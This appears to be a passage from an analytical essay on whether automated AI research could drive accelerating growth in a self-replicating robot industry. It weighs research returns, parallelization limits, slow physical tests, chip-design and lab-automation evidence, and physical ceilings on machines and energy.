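The simulation is better evidence about the mechanism than about dates for robots. It is calibrated to AI, where progress has been unusually fast, and its six-year figure assumes that software research has been fully automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how strongly they would hold back progress. Much of this literature comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Tom Davidson co-wrote *The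 Industrial Explosion*, the innovation-network paper and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the three papers do not independently confirm one another.

Forethought gives rough probabilities that three feedback loops in AI could each sustain accelerating progress, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Feedback loop | Probability that it accelerates by itself | Combined with the loops above it |
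|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | 50% | – |
| AI designs better chips | 65% | 75% |
| AI and robots build more chips | 80% | 90% |

The essay combines loops by adding their values of r and checking whether the total exceeds 1, just as the condition r + γ > 1 does for research and machine-building. These values depend heavily on judgement. The estimate for chip design starts with an r of about 5, then lowers it to 3 because people's thinking is only part of the cost of chip research. It doubles r to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. It then lowers r to about 4 to account for fishing out, and somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits.

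Forethought gives chip production the highest probability, even though it involves the slowest physical work. It argues that doubling the robots already doubles their output, so any improvement in robot technology is enough for acceleration. The 80% is therefore mostly a judgement about γ. If γ were well below 1, acceleration would require larger improvements in robot technology, and the essay gives little evidence on how far scarce materials could lower γ.

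### Why software needs higher returns than robots

Writers on AI progress often treat an r of 1 as the dividing line. Chan and colleagues, for instance, write that progress in AI software fades if r is below 1, holds steady if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. By that standard, the economy-wide value of 0.32 would seem to rule out an industrial explosion.

The standard is different because the software loop assumes a fixed stock of computers. The number of AI researchers can grow only if better software lets the same computers run more of them, so all the growth in research effort has to come from improvements in technology. In a robot industry, the number of computers also grows. With a γ of 1, this growth continues by itself, and research only has to add to it.

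Software may meet its higher threshold. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with wide uncertainty. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back. They expect software to respond sooner than hardware because developers can use a better AI system almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

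### Growth without a singularity

In the two-equation model, doubling times that shrink by a constant percentage add up to a finite total. At a β of 3.1 and a γ of 1, infinitely many doublings fit into 6.4 years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar pattern in 1985. If AI took two years to double the speed of computers, then one year, then six months, and so on, the speed would become infinite after four years.

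The philosopher Toby Ord argues that such results depend on treating feedback as instantaneous. Each trip around a feedback loop takes time, which he calls the *generation time*. For robots, this would be the time from starting to build a new factory until its own robots can start building the next. A finite period can contain infinitely many generations only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each generation.

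Growth can accelerate even with a minimum generation time. In the earlier example of factories that take nine months to build, the stock doubles in about 17 months. If A rises a hundredfold, the doubling time falls to about two months. The stock can double in less time than it takes to build one factory because each factory starts many others at once. Without the delay, the same improvement would reduce the doubling time to less than four days.

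The delay therefore weakens the benefit of better technology without reversing it. The first doubling of A saves about six months, but once the doubling time is two months, another doubling of A saves only about a week and a half. This shrinking benefit resembles the effect of a high β, although research has not become harder.

### Measuring returns to research when machines do it

Applying the condition r + γ > 1 requires an estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate it for AI research, and most of their method would carry over to machinery. As with chips, they compare the growth of the technology with the growth of research effort. They use an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The number of researchers and the computing power used for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

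To combine different kinds of research input, they weight the growth of each by its share of spending. Suppose a robot maker spends 40% of its research budget on engineers, 40% on test equipment and 20% on AI. If these inputs grow by 5%, 10% and 100% a year, research effort grows by 26%. If the company's robots improve by 5% a year, r is about 0.2. Counting only the engineers would give an r of 1, which overstates the returns to research about fivefold.

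Research effort is usually measured as spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, but that would also be misleading here. The measure works when most of the money pays for people or for things whose prices rise at a similar rate. If the price of AI labour falls while wages rise, dividing by wages understates how much research the money buys, and r comes out too high. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index corrects for this in AI research.

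They then ask whether AI already contributes enough to its own development to sustain acceleration without more computers or researchers. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. If r is 1, self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the index to make research at least 15% more productive. After the index had risen 16 points, engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but the feedback is getting stronger.

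This conclusion is sensitive to the first input. Cunningham and colleagues also list a recent estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, below the 9% they derive from the engineers' reports. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

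For robots, all of these inputs are less certain, including the rate at which the technology improves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. A robot maker could easily ask its own managers the same question about engineers and test equipment. If doubling the engineers alone would achieve little, a large AI workforce would need many more machines to test its ideas on.

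## What a very large AI research workforce can speed up

If AI matched human researchers and kept improving, research labour could grow faster than any industry has ever had to absorb. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that total research effort would then grow about ten-millionfold in a decade, which they consider conservative. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From AGI to ASI* that if recent trends continue for another ten years, developers could run about ten billion copies of an AI system for each one they can run today. Both figures cover only cognitive work, while better robots also need prototypes, tests and new tooling. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecast.

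### One improvement from design to field data

Suppose a robot maker wants a lighter gearbox for a robot's knee. The durations below are invented. The third column gives the shortest time each step could take if all the thinking in it were instant.

| Step | Today | With instant thinking | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 18 weeks | 0 weeks | – |
| Simulation | 9 weeks | 1 week | running the calculations |
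| Prototype | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | cutting and hardening the gears |
| Endurance test | 9 weeks | 9 weeks | 1,500 hours of running under load |
| Production-line change | 8 weeks | 3 weeks | making new tools and trial batches |
| Total | 50 weeks | 15 weeks | |

More thinking shortens the design step the most. AI engineers could compare thousands of tooth shapes in the time a human team needs for a dozen. They could also set up simulations faster, but the results are only as accurate as the measurements of real steel and grease they rely on. In the prototype and production-line steps, more thinking helps with choosing suppliers, programming machine tools and planning the new layout. The endurance test still takes nine weeks because the gears have to turn for 1,500 hours before anyone can measure the resulting wear.

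Field data arrive even later, since some faults appear only after a year in a dusty warehouse. AI could trace the cause of a failure within minutes of receiving the data, but the failure has to happen first. The table leaves this step out because the company can sell the gearbox in the meantime.

The fifteen-week minimum limits how often the company can use test results from one gearbox to design the next. The company could work on the motor and the frame at the same time, so the minimum does not limit how many improvements it can make in a year.

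### Duplication and sequence

Working on many things at once also makes research less efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 100 times the research effort over a year would give only about 30 times the progress, which implies a λ of about 0.74 (100^0.74 ≈ 30). Their calculations use 0.75, which they took from Bloom and colleagues rather than measuring it themselves. Bloom and colleagues' main results assume a λ of 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite an earlier paper by Jones and Williams for evidence that λ is above 0.5. At 0.5, 100 times the effort would give only 10 times the progress.

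One reason for the loss is that researchers repeat each other's work. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research in the age of AI, warns that separate projects may rediscover the same innovations, which dilutes their returns. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent effect to laboratories hiring weaker researchers as they expand. AI copies would avoid that problem, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect λ to be closer to 1 for AI than for people.

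Some research also has to happen in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models new insights as coming one after another, so extra copies of an AI system do not produce them any sooner. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from an experiment. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could still do a year of such work in about four days, but in hardware research it would also have to wait for the machinery to run.

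The value of λ matters far more for a huge increase in research effort than for a small one. The table shows how many times faster technology would improve at first, before further improvements get harder.

| Rule | 100 times the effort | 10 million times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 100 | 10 million |
| λ = 0.75 | 32 | 180,000 |
| λ = 0.5 | 10 | 3,200 |
| Logarithmic | 4.5 | 13 |

Under the alternative logarithmic rule, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. The rule describes a workforce that first does the tasks it can do in parallel, then runs out of them and has to wait for experiments.

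For small changes from today's effort, the logarithmic rule predicts the same gains as a λ of 0.75, so the two are hard to tell apart using data from gradual expansions. For a ten-millionfold increase in effort, their predictions differ by a factor of more than 10,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in a decade, but concede that the case for this would no longer be clear if the logarithmic rule held.

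### Epoch AI's analysis of parallel research

Trammell (2026) develops this idea for Epoch AI in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starting from a difference between production and research. A company with twice the workers, land and machines can make at least twice as many robots, because it can do everything twice. But if two research teams do the same work, they produce the same blueprint, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

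In standard growth models, including the idea production function, progress can become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test several rounds of changes.

He therefore adds another input, *parallelization technology*, which is whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. For example, an accurate simulator of the assembly line would let engineers test many changes at once, so the factory could absorb more research effort.

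Whether automated research leads to an explosion then depends on how quickly this capacity grows:

- If it grows at least as fast as research effort, the standard result still holds.
- If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

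Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we could learn little from historical data about how much research effort a field can absorb, and he notes that economists have barely studied the question. An r above 1 for AI software would therefore no longer be enough to predict accelerating progress, but an r below 1 would still rule it out if the stock of computers were fixed.

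Copies of an AI system can share code and experiment logs directly, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully collaborate. But today's copies have the same biases. In his example, one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins.

Trammell mainly applies his model to AI software, where improvements have to come from a fixed stock of computers. The same constraint is probably tighter for machines, because many of their tests take weeks, but its consequences are milder, because a robot industry with a γ of 1 keeps doubling even without research.

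If each round of improvement takes at least fifteen weeks and can raise A by only 6%, however large the AI workforce grows, then A grows about 22% a year. Starting from a doubling time of one year, ten doublings take about five and a half years instead of ten, and the tenth takes about four months. This cap rules out a singularity, but doubling times keep shortening.

### Cheap thinking and slow tests

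Physical work would limit progress even if AI researchers never duplicated anything. In the gearbox example, 15 of the 50 weeks remain however fast the thinking is. That is 30% of the original time, so development can become at most 3.3 times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same reasoning to science in general, using a rule from computer design known as Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction f of the work k times faster, then:

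overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

If thinking takes up 70% of a project's time, doing it ten times faster makes the whole project 2.7 times faster. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic because the bottlenecks may change.

If AI makes thinking nearly free, a company could spend the money it saves on more tests and choose those tests more carefully. Benjamin Jones, who also proposed the burden of knowledge, models this choice in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into tasks, such as design, prototyping and testing, and assumes that greatly improving one task has limited benefit if the others lag behind.

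In his examples, the rate of progress depends on the harmonic mean of output across tasks, so the weakest tasks have the most influence. Equipment, materials and buildings account for about a third of R&D spending. If AI became infinitely good at half of the tasks this spending covers, progress would be 1.44 times as fast, rising to 2.25 times if it became infinitely good at all of them.

Larger gains require AI to take over human tasks as well. The limit is then 4 times if AI automates a quarter of those tasks and 225 times if it automates 90%. But both figures also assume infinitely productive laboratory equipment, and Jones notes that telescopes, centrifuges and similar machines would make such gains even harder to achieve. He expects research fields that depend heavily on experiments to speed up least.

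The next table applies Jones's formula to a research budget with 30% initially spent on building and testing. It shows how many times faster progress becomes as thinking gets cheaper. The rows differ in how well extra thinking can substitute for testing.

| Can thinking replace tests? | Thinking 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Partly, as in Jones's examples | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11 |
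| Easily, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume | 5.0 | 25 | no limit |

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their 30% on American data about the share of R&D spending that does not pay for labour. When they combine it with duplication, using a λ of 0.75, a hundred times as much thinking makes progress 11 times as fast, compared with 32 times with duplication alone. Making progress ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 22 times with duplication alone.

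Their formula implies that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of tests, which is hard to believe for endurance tests. The opposite assumption, that thinking can't replace any tests, is too strict, because good engineers often use old results to avoid running a new test. The middle row seems most plausible for machinery, but it is an illustration, not an estimate for robots.

A step's share of spending can also be a poor guide to how long it takes. An endurance test costs little more than a test rig and electricity, but it takes nine of the fifteen weeks that remain in the gearbox example. A company could double its testing budget without getting the result any sooner.

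MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could compensate for slow progress elsewhere. That may be true of technology on average, but it is less relevant to A for robots, which depends on particular machines.

### Learning more from each experiment

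MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if tests are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing them well and analysing the results. Two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI to generate plenty of ideas in their own field, and thought the harder task was to tell good ones from bad. If AI could reject most bad gearbox designs before anyone built them, the nine weeks of testing would go to better candidates.

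In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a commenter suggested that with highly capable AI, halving the cost of a robot would permanently take fewer doublings of production. A co-author expected a one-time gain instead. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot built, costs would drop quickly and then follow the old pattern.

The arithmetic supports the author if AI's advantage stays at tenfold. The first doubling of total production after the switch to AI would provide as much experience as 3.5 doublings did before. The second would be worth 1.5 doublings, the third 1.2, and later ones barely more than one.

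The commenter replied that the advantage might keep growing. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first try, whereas earlier cultures might have needed a thousand failures to reach the same design. The author agreed that AI might discover research methods that are as great an advance as the scientific method was. If those gains came gradually, they could look like a permanently faster rate of learning.

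A one-time gain raises the constant in the idea production function, and a lasting change in the rate lowers β. Suppose β is 3.1, γ is 1 and research effort grows with the machine stock. Multiplying the constant by ten eventually makes A about 75% higher than it would otherwise be at the same machine stock. Halving β makes no difference at first, but in the long run each doubling of the stock takes 24% less time than the one before, instead of 16% less.

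Historical estimates of β already include the effect of better research methods, such as computer-aided design. AI would therefore lower β only if it improved those methods faster than people have.

### More robots to run the tests

A growing robot industry can also build more test equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to first move people into running experiments, perhaps under AI direction, and later automate that work with robots. If the number of test rigs grows in proportion to the number of robots, the industry can test twice as many gearboxes each time the number of robots doubles.

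More equipment does not shorten any single test. A hundred rigs can test a hundred designs in nine weeks, but they cannot test one design in a few hours. Splitting a 1,500-hour test across a hundred identical gearboxes, at 15 hours each, would reveal faults that occur at random but miss wear that begins only after the same gears have run for a thousand hours. Similarly, a million working robots collect a million hours of field data every hour, but it still takes a year to learn how any of them performs after a year of use.

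Engineers can speed up some tests by running parts hotter or under heavier loads than in normal use. To interpret the results, they rely on long tests that show how damage under those conditions relates to ordinary wear. Research produces these shortcuts, as it does the faster chips that Trammell says would shorten AI experiments.

Fixed test times matter more as the industry grows faster. If its stock doubles every year, the industry has time for three or four fifteen-week rounds of development per doubling. If the stock doubles every two months, there is time for just over half a round, so the stock would double before the next design was finished.

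### Evidence from chip design

Chip designers do most of their work on computers, so AI agents can attempt nearly all of it. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that an agent from their company, Verkor, designed a simple processor in 12 hours. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), they describe an improved version that spent 80 hours designing a much larger circuit that speeds up language models. *ChipOmni* (2026) presents another agent that works without human help once it has started. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) kept an engineer involved, especially in debugging.

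| Project | Starting point | Result | Last stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, first version | 219-word specification | simple processor | layout |
| Krishna and colleagues, second version | short brief, published algorithm and existing software | circuit for language models | layout for a reprogrammable chip, tested in simulation |
| *ChipOmni* | written specification | processor with memory and connections to other devices | layout that passed final design checks |
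| Mohammed | optional specification and an engineer's guidance | two simple processors | one ran on a reprogrammable chip |

These demonstrations are impressive, but none compares an agent with a human team on the same task, so they do not measure a speed-up. Krishna and colleagues note that a new chip normally takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million. The agent designed only one part of a chip and stopped before manufacturing, so dividing 18 months by its 80 hours, which gives a speed-up of over 160 times, is not a fair comparison. The company says its first processor performed about as well as an Intel model from 2011.

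Mistakes in chips also cost much more than mistakes in software because chips have to be manufactured. According to Krishna and colleagues, a set of masks (the stencils that print the circuits) costs over $30 million for the most advanced chips, and a serious bug can require a new set. On the larger design, their agent spent much of its effort tracing small numerical discrepancies to check whether they were bugs, even before there was a chip to test. A shortage of servers limited the full simulation to very short inputs.

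*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents for chip design, describes a "Sim-to-Silicon Gap" and treats the lack of industrial-grade benchmarks as the main barrier to adoption. AI may already have improved some manufactured chips. Genewein and colleagues list circuit optimisations for production chips among recent AI achievements but do not report how much development time these saved.

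### Evidence from automated laboratories

Materials research has produced better measurements. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and automated equipment carries it out. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that compared this approach with another way of choosing experiments. In the median comparison, the other method needed six times as many experiments to reach the same result. The advantage tended to grow with the number of variables, which is encouraging for work on machines with many interacting parts.

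The sixfold figure probably overstates the gain over a good engineer, because most studies compared the software with random choices. Most also simulated the comparison using data from past experiments. They often left out the work of setting up the laboratory and deciding which range of conditions to explore.

A few studies made and tested new physical samples to compare software that chooses experiments with simpler sampling plans. In one, software that chose 85 manufacturing conditions for solar cells found four times as many high-performing films as a plan that spread its tests evenly. In another, software found a catalyst 2.3 times as active as the best from random sampling. Both improvements were at laboratory scale only.

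The review measures how many experiments a laboratory saves, which can differ greatly from how much time it saves. Suppose an engineer needs 60 randomly chosen endurance tests to find a good gearbox, AI needs 10, and each test takes nine weeks. With enough rigs, all 60 random tests can run at once and finish in nine weeks. If AI has to see each result before choosing the next test, its 10 tests take 90 weeks. Running them in two batches of five would take 18 weeks, but AI would have fewer results to guide its choices. Choosing experiments one at a time therefore works best when each is quick or expensive.

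### Evidence from AI software

The clearest example of AI agents doing research at scale comes from software. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two commercial coding agents entered a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Over two weeks they made about 10,000 attempts and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The fixed target makes this improvement easy to verify. But the company was reporting on its own project and did not measure how long human researchers would have needed.

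METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that such results are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report the successes. The contest also did not test whether more agents make faster progress. Trammell proposes testing this by having increasingly large groups of agents work on the same problem for a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

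Even a good estimate of λ from such an experiment would apply only to software. Each attempt in the contest used about an hour and a half of computing time on one chip. Ten thousand endurance tests of 1,500 hours each would occupy one test rig for about 1,700 years, or 1,700 rigs for a year.

### Mechanical design and robot training

The available figures for mechanical engineering are projections. McKinsey's *R&D recharged by AI* estimates that AI could nearly double the pace of product design in electronics but raise it by only 25% in commercial aerospace. The amount of physical testing does not fully explain these estimates, since McKinsey also thinks AI could more than double research output in pharmaceuticals, where new drugs need slow human trials. The estimates are also not evidence that any aircraft part reached production sooner. A controlled study could give teams with and without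 AI the same gearbox to improve and measure how long each took to produce one that passed an endurance test.

Robot control software is easier to develop in simulation than gearboxes are. Developers can have thousands of simulated robots practise a task at once, and vary friction, weight and sensor errors so that the skill also works on a real machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work on this kind of training by Muratore et al. and Torne et al. as an example of simulation replacing physical experiments, but they do not estimate the speed-up.

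This type of training could raise A without new hardware if robots learned to assemble other robots faster. More computers would also shorten the training, though they would not shorten an endurance test. Developers would still have to check the skill on real robots, because a simulation may be wrong about how a cable bends or how a worn gripper slips. If the skill fails, they can measure how the real robot's behavior differs from the simulation, correct the simulator and train again. A shortage of test robots would matter less in a growing industry, but a fault that appears only after months of use would still take months to find.

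## How much improvement is left in machines and factories

The idea production function sets no ceiling on A, but physics limits how much some parts of real machines can improve. No smelter can turn ore into aluminium with less energy than the chemical reaction requires, however many researchers work on the problem.

### Hard ceilings and design ceilings

The minimum energy for smelting is a hard physical limit because it applies to every possible smelter. Other limits apply only to one design. For example, propeller aircraft lose efficiency as they approach the speed of sound, but engineers got past this limit by building jets. Some things, such as how well software can plan a factory's work, have no apparent limit.

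It can be hard to tell which kind of ceiling a technology faces. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current approach, and about a millionfold in total before they come close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. That limit applies only to computers that erase information as they work, so reversible computers, which would not, could conceivably go further. AI chips currently double in computing power per dollar about every two years. At that pace, a 100-fold improvement would take about 13 years and a millionfold one about 40.

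Once A reaches a ceiling, doubling times stop shortening, and if γ is 1 they stay constant. The table starts from a doubling time of one year and assumes that β is 3.1, λ is 1 and research effort grows with the machine stock.

| Ceiling on A | Shortest doubling time | Growth of the machine stock before A gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the starting level | 4 months | about 90-fold |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | about 13,000-fold |
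| 100 times | under 4 days | about 160 million-fold |

A distant ceiling on A would be hard to detect from historical estimates of β. Suppose progress slows in proportion to the share of possible improvement engineers have already made. When A is at a tenth of its ceiling, the ceiling slows progress by only 10%, which is too little to notice in most data. At nine-tenths, it slows progress by 90%, and a forecast based on the earlier β would be far too optimistic.

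For doubling times to lengthen, something else has to get worse as industry grows. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays by Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how much worse. Binder starts with official tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. He uses them to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI replaced all workers, all output went into new capital, and technology otherwise stayed the same. If plants also ran around the clock, as in wartime, the economy would double in size every ten and a half months.

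If mines and oil wells needed five times as much equipment for the same output, the doubling time would rise to 17 months, and at twenty times as much, to just over four years. Most of this effect comes from oil and gas. Binder expects the equipment needed for copper and similar metals to rise only two- to threefold over the first several doublings, which would hardly slow growth. But building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power and batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would give a doubling time of about 18 months. Doubling times would then lengthen, even though no machine had become worse, until solar technology improved enough to compensate.

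### Present performance and theoretical limits

The next table compares the main parts of a robot economy with their physical limits. The motor figure is a general engineering value, and the others come from Binder or follow from his figures.

| Part | Present performance | Theoretical limit | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | over 90% efficient in large industrial models | 100% | about 1.1-fold |
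| Gear reducers | depends on the type | no agreed limit on load per kilogram | unknown |
| Iron-air batteries (proposed design) | 3.8 units of energy to build each unit of storage | 1.1 units | 3.5-fold |
| Running hours of machinery | 15-month doubling time on today's shifts | 6.6 months at 168 hours a week | 2.3-fold |
| Iron and aluminium smelting | about twice the minimum energy | energy of the chemical reaction | 2-fold |
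| Factory construction | 1–2 years, or 168 days at best | no agreed limit | unknown |

In a robot's arm, a motor's strength for its weight matters more than its efficiency, which is a poor measure of that strength. A motor can get only so strong for its weight because its iron can carry only so much magnetism and stronger currents heat the windings until the insulation fails. Better cooling reduces the heat but doesn't change the iron's limit. In gear reducers, the pressure where the teeth meet eventually cracks the steel, so a smaller gearbox for the same load needs a stronger material or a different arrangement of teeth. These limits don't give a single figure for how much a robot's joints could improve.

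Batteries face a more definite limit because the chemical bonds in a material determine both how much energy it can store and how much energy is needed to make it. Binder's iron-air design avoids part of this problem by using iron ore, which costs almost nothing. It returns only about 55% of the electricity put into it, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material. A robot that stays in one place can use a cable instead of a battery.

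Machines cannot run for more than 168 hours a week, so any further gain has to come from working faster. Heat at the cutting edge limits how fast a machine tool can cut metal. High-speed steel tools raised that limit, and carbide tools later raised it again, each cutting several times faster than the tools before them. Casting or moulding a part can avoid most of the cutting. No one has calculated a comparable limit for assembly, because it depends on how many parts a product has and how they fit together.

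Smelting has the firmest limit in the table. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed this. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more equipment to recover heat. This may not be an improvement for a self-reproducing industry, which would have to build the extra equipment again at every doubling. A large gap between current energy use and the minimum doesn't guarantee progress. Titanium makers still rely on an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

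Binder thinks robot crews could build a large plant in three to six months, compared with 168 days for Tesla's plant in Shanghai. Because builders install materials gradually, the average piece of capital sits unused for only about half the construction time. An average delay of three months for buildings would lengthen his doubling time from ten and a half months to just over eleven, and a delay of two years would lengthen it to 17. Refining copper takes only about a week, and most other steps in making materials take less than two days.

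### Using less material

In Binder's calculations, the largest source of improvement is using less material for the same job, which efficiency limits leave out. His main example is the *energy payback time* of solar power, or how long a system takes to generate the energy needed to build it. For large installations of today's silicon panels, this is about a year. Much of the panels' weight helps them survive outdoors for 25 years, but in an industry that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year has already generated the energy needed to build its replacement.

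Binder therefore designs a plastic solar film that robots would roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and its two light-absorbing layers are each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. With today's methods of making materials, the film, its iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line would together take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build them. If every material were made with the minimum possible energy, it would take a little over three days.

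The new design gives about a 35-fold improvement, and perfect chemistry would add only another threefold. The film's efficiency could at most double, from 22–25% to the theoretical limit of 46% for a panel with two absorbing layers. Judged only by efficiency and smelting energy, solar power would have seemed to have little room left to improve.

The power system would still take longer than ten days to double, because the factories that make it also need energy and time. With these included, Binder calculates a minimum doubling time of 16 days. Across four versions of the system, with various transport delays, the minimum ranges from about ten days to a month.

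These are limits for a design that nobody has built. The absorbing layers use a type of cell that manufacturers have not yet produced at scale. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Binder also used an AI system to help design the components and estimate the size of the factories. He argues that the rough result doesn't depend on any one material, which seems fair. But the result applies only to energy. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and he accepts that they could be harder to speed up and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

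### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Suppose half the cost of making a new robot never falls and the other half falls tenfold. The total drops from 100 to 50 + 5 = 55, a reduction by a factor of only 1.8. The same arithmetic limits how much a fall in the cost of thinking can speed up research, but here it applies to A itself.

| Share of cost that never falls | Rest falls 10-fold | Rest falls 100-fold | Rest is free |
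|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times cheaper | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first case, A can never more than double, and a doubling time of one year can never fall below six months. The part that does not improve also rises from half of the total cost to 91% once the other half has fallen tenfold.

Binder's data show how this could happen. For each industry, he calculates how long its capital, including what its suppliers use, takes to produce enough of the industry's product to replace itself. These figures leave out capital that exists only to serve human workers. Eliminating that capital is one of several savings Binder considers possible with existing technology.

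| Industry | Payback time, present energy mix | Payback time, all-electric with today's solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Doubling time of the whole economy** | **7 months** | **17 months** |

With today's solar panels, the power industry would take at least 13 months to double even if everything else were free, so it accounts for most of the 17-month doubling time. With the present energy mix, the doubling time is seven months, and no single industry is nearly slow enough to explain it. Growth takes that long because a machine-tool factory also needs buildings, steel, electronics and power, and each of those industries needs the others. If energy were free, the doubling time would fall only to five and a half months, because machine tools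 and steel would then limit growth.

Assuming a fixed cost share is too pessimistic when engineers can replace the expensive part. For example, they can wind motors and transformers with aluminium instead of copper. Binder estimates that this makes them about 1.3 times larger and heavier for the same output, though a commenter doubts that they would be heavier. A copper shortage would therefore reduce robots' performance somewhat, but it wouldn't stop companies from making them. The shortage of reducers that currently limits humanoid production, according to Epoch AI, likewise comes from a lack of factories, not a physical limit.

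Chips are harder to replace. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a version of Binder's first essay, suspected that advanced chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the capital, and that an industry could offset long delivery times by building more chip factories in advance. He conceded that he had not studied the matter in detail and that a chip bottleneck might not be visible in his data because it could be contained within a larger industry.

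### Comparison with living things

Animals reproduce far faster than factories do, and Davidson and Hadshar use this to argue that doubling times of days or weeks are possible. At 29°C a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could thus become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. Since flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy, they also offer the example of rats, whose population can double in about six weeks. They chose animals with brains because a useful replicator has to respond to its surroundings and eventually make things other than copies of itself.

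The comparison leaves out the supply chain. Flies and rats in good conditions eat food that plants and other organisms have already made, so their doubling time is like that of a robot factory that doesn't have to make its own steel, chips or electricity. Algae are a fairer comparison because they need only light and simple nutrients. According to Binder, the fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or form large, stable structures.

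Some readers thought the biological limit was too slow. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator, when the cheetah isn't the fastest possible vehicle. A co-author agreed that the note was wrong to call the animal figures an upper bound on speed. Machines might replicate faster than anything that evolved, or they might be slower than flies because they have to be able to rebuild a whole economy, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

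Another commenter suggested combining the two approaches. If AI could design fly-sized organisms that merged into larger bodies, a thousand of them, doubling in number every two days, would reach the mass of ten billion 100-kilogram robots in 100 days. The arithmetic is right, but the last doubling alone would need at least half a billion tonnes of food in two days. The co-author objected that metamorphosis changes a single animal rather than joining millions together. He or she also noted that larger and more sophisticated organisms consistently take longer to reproduce.

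### Self-replicating factories and molecular manufacturing

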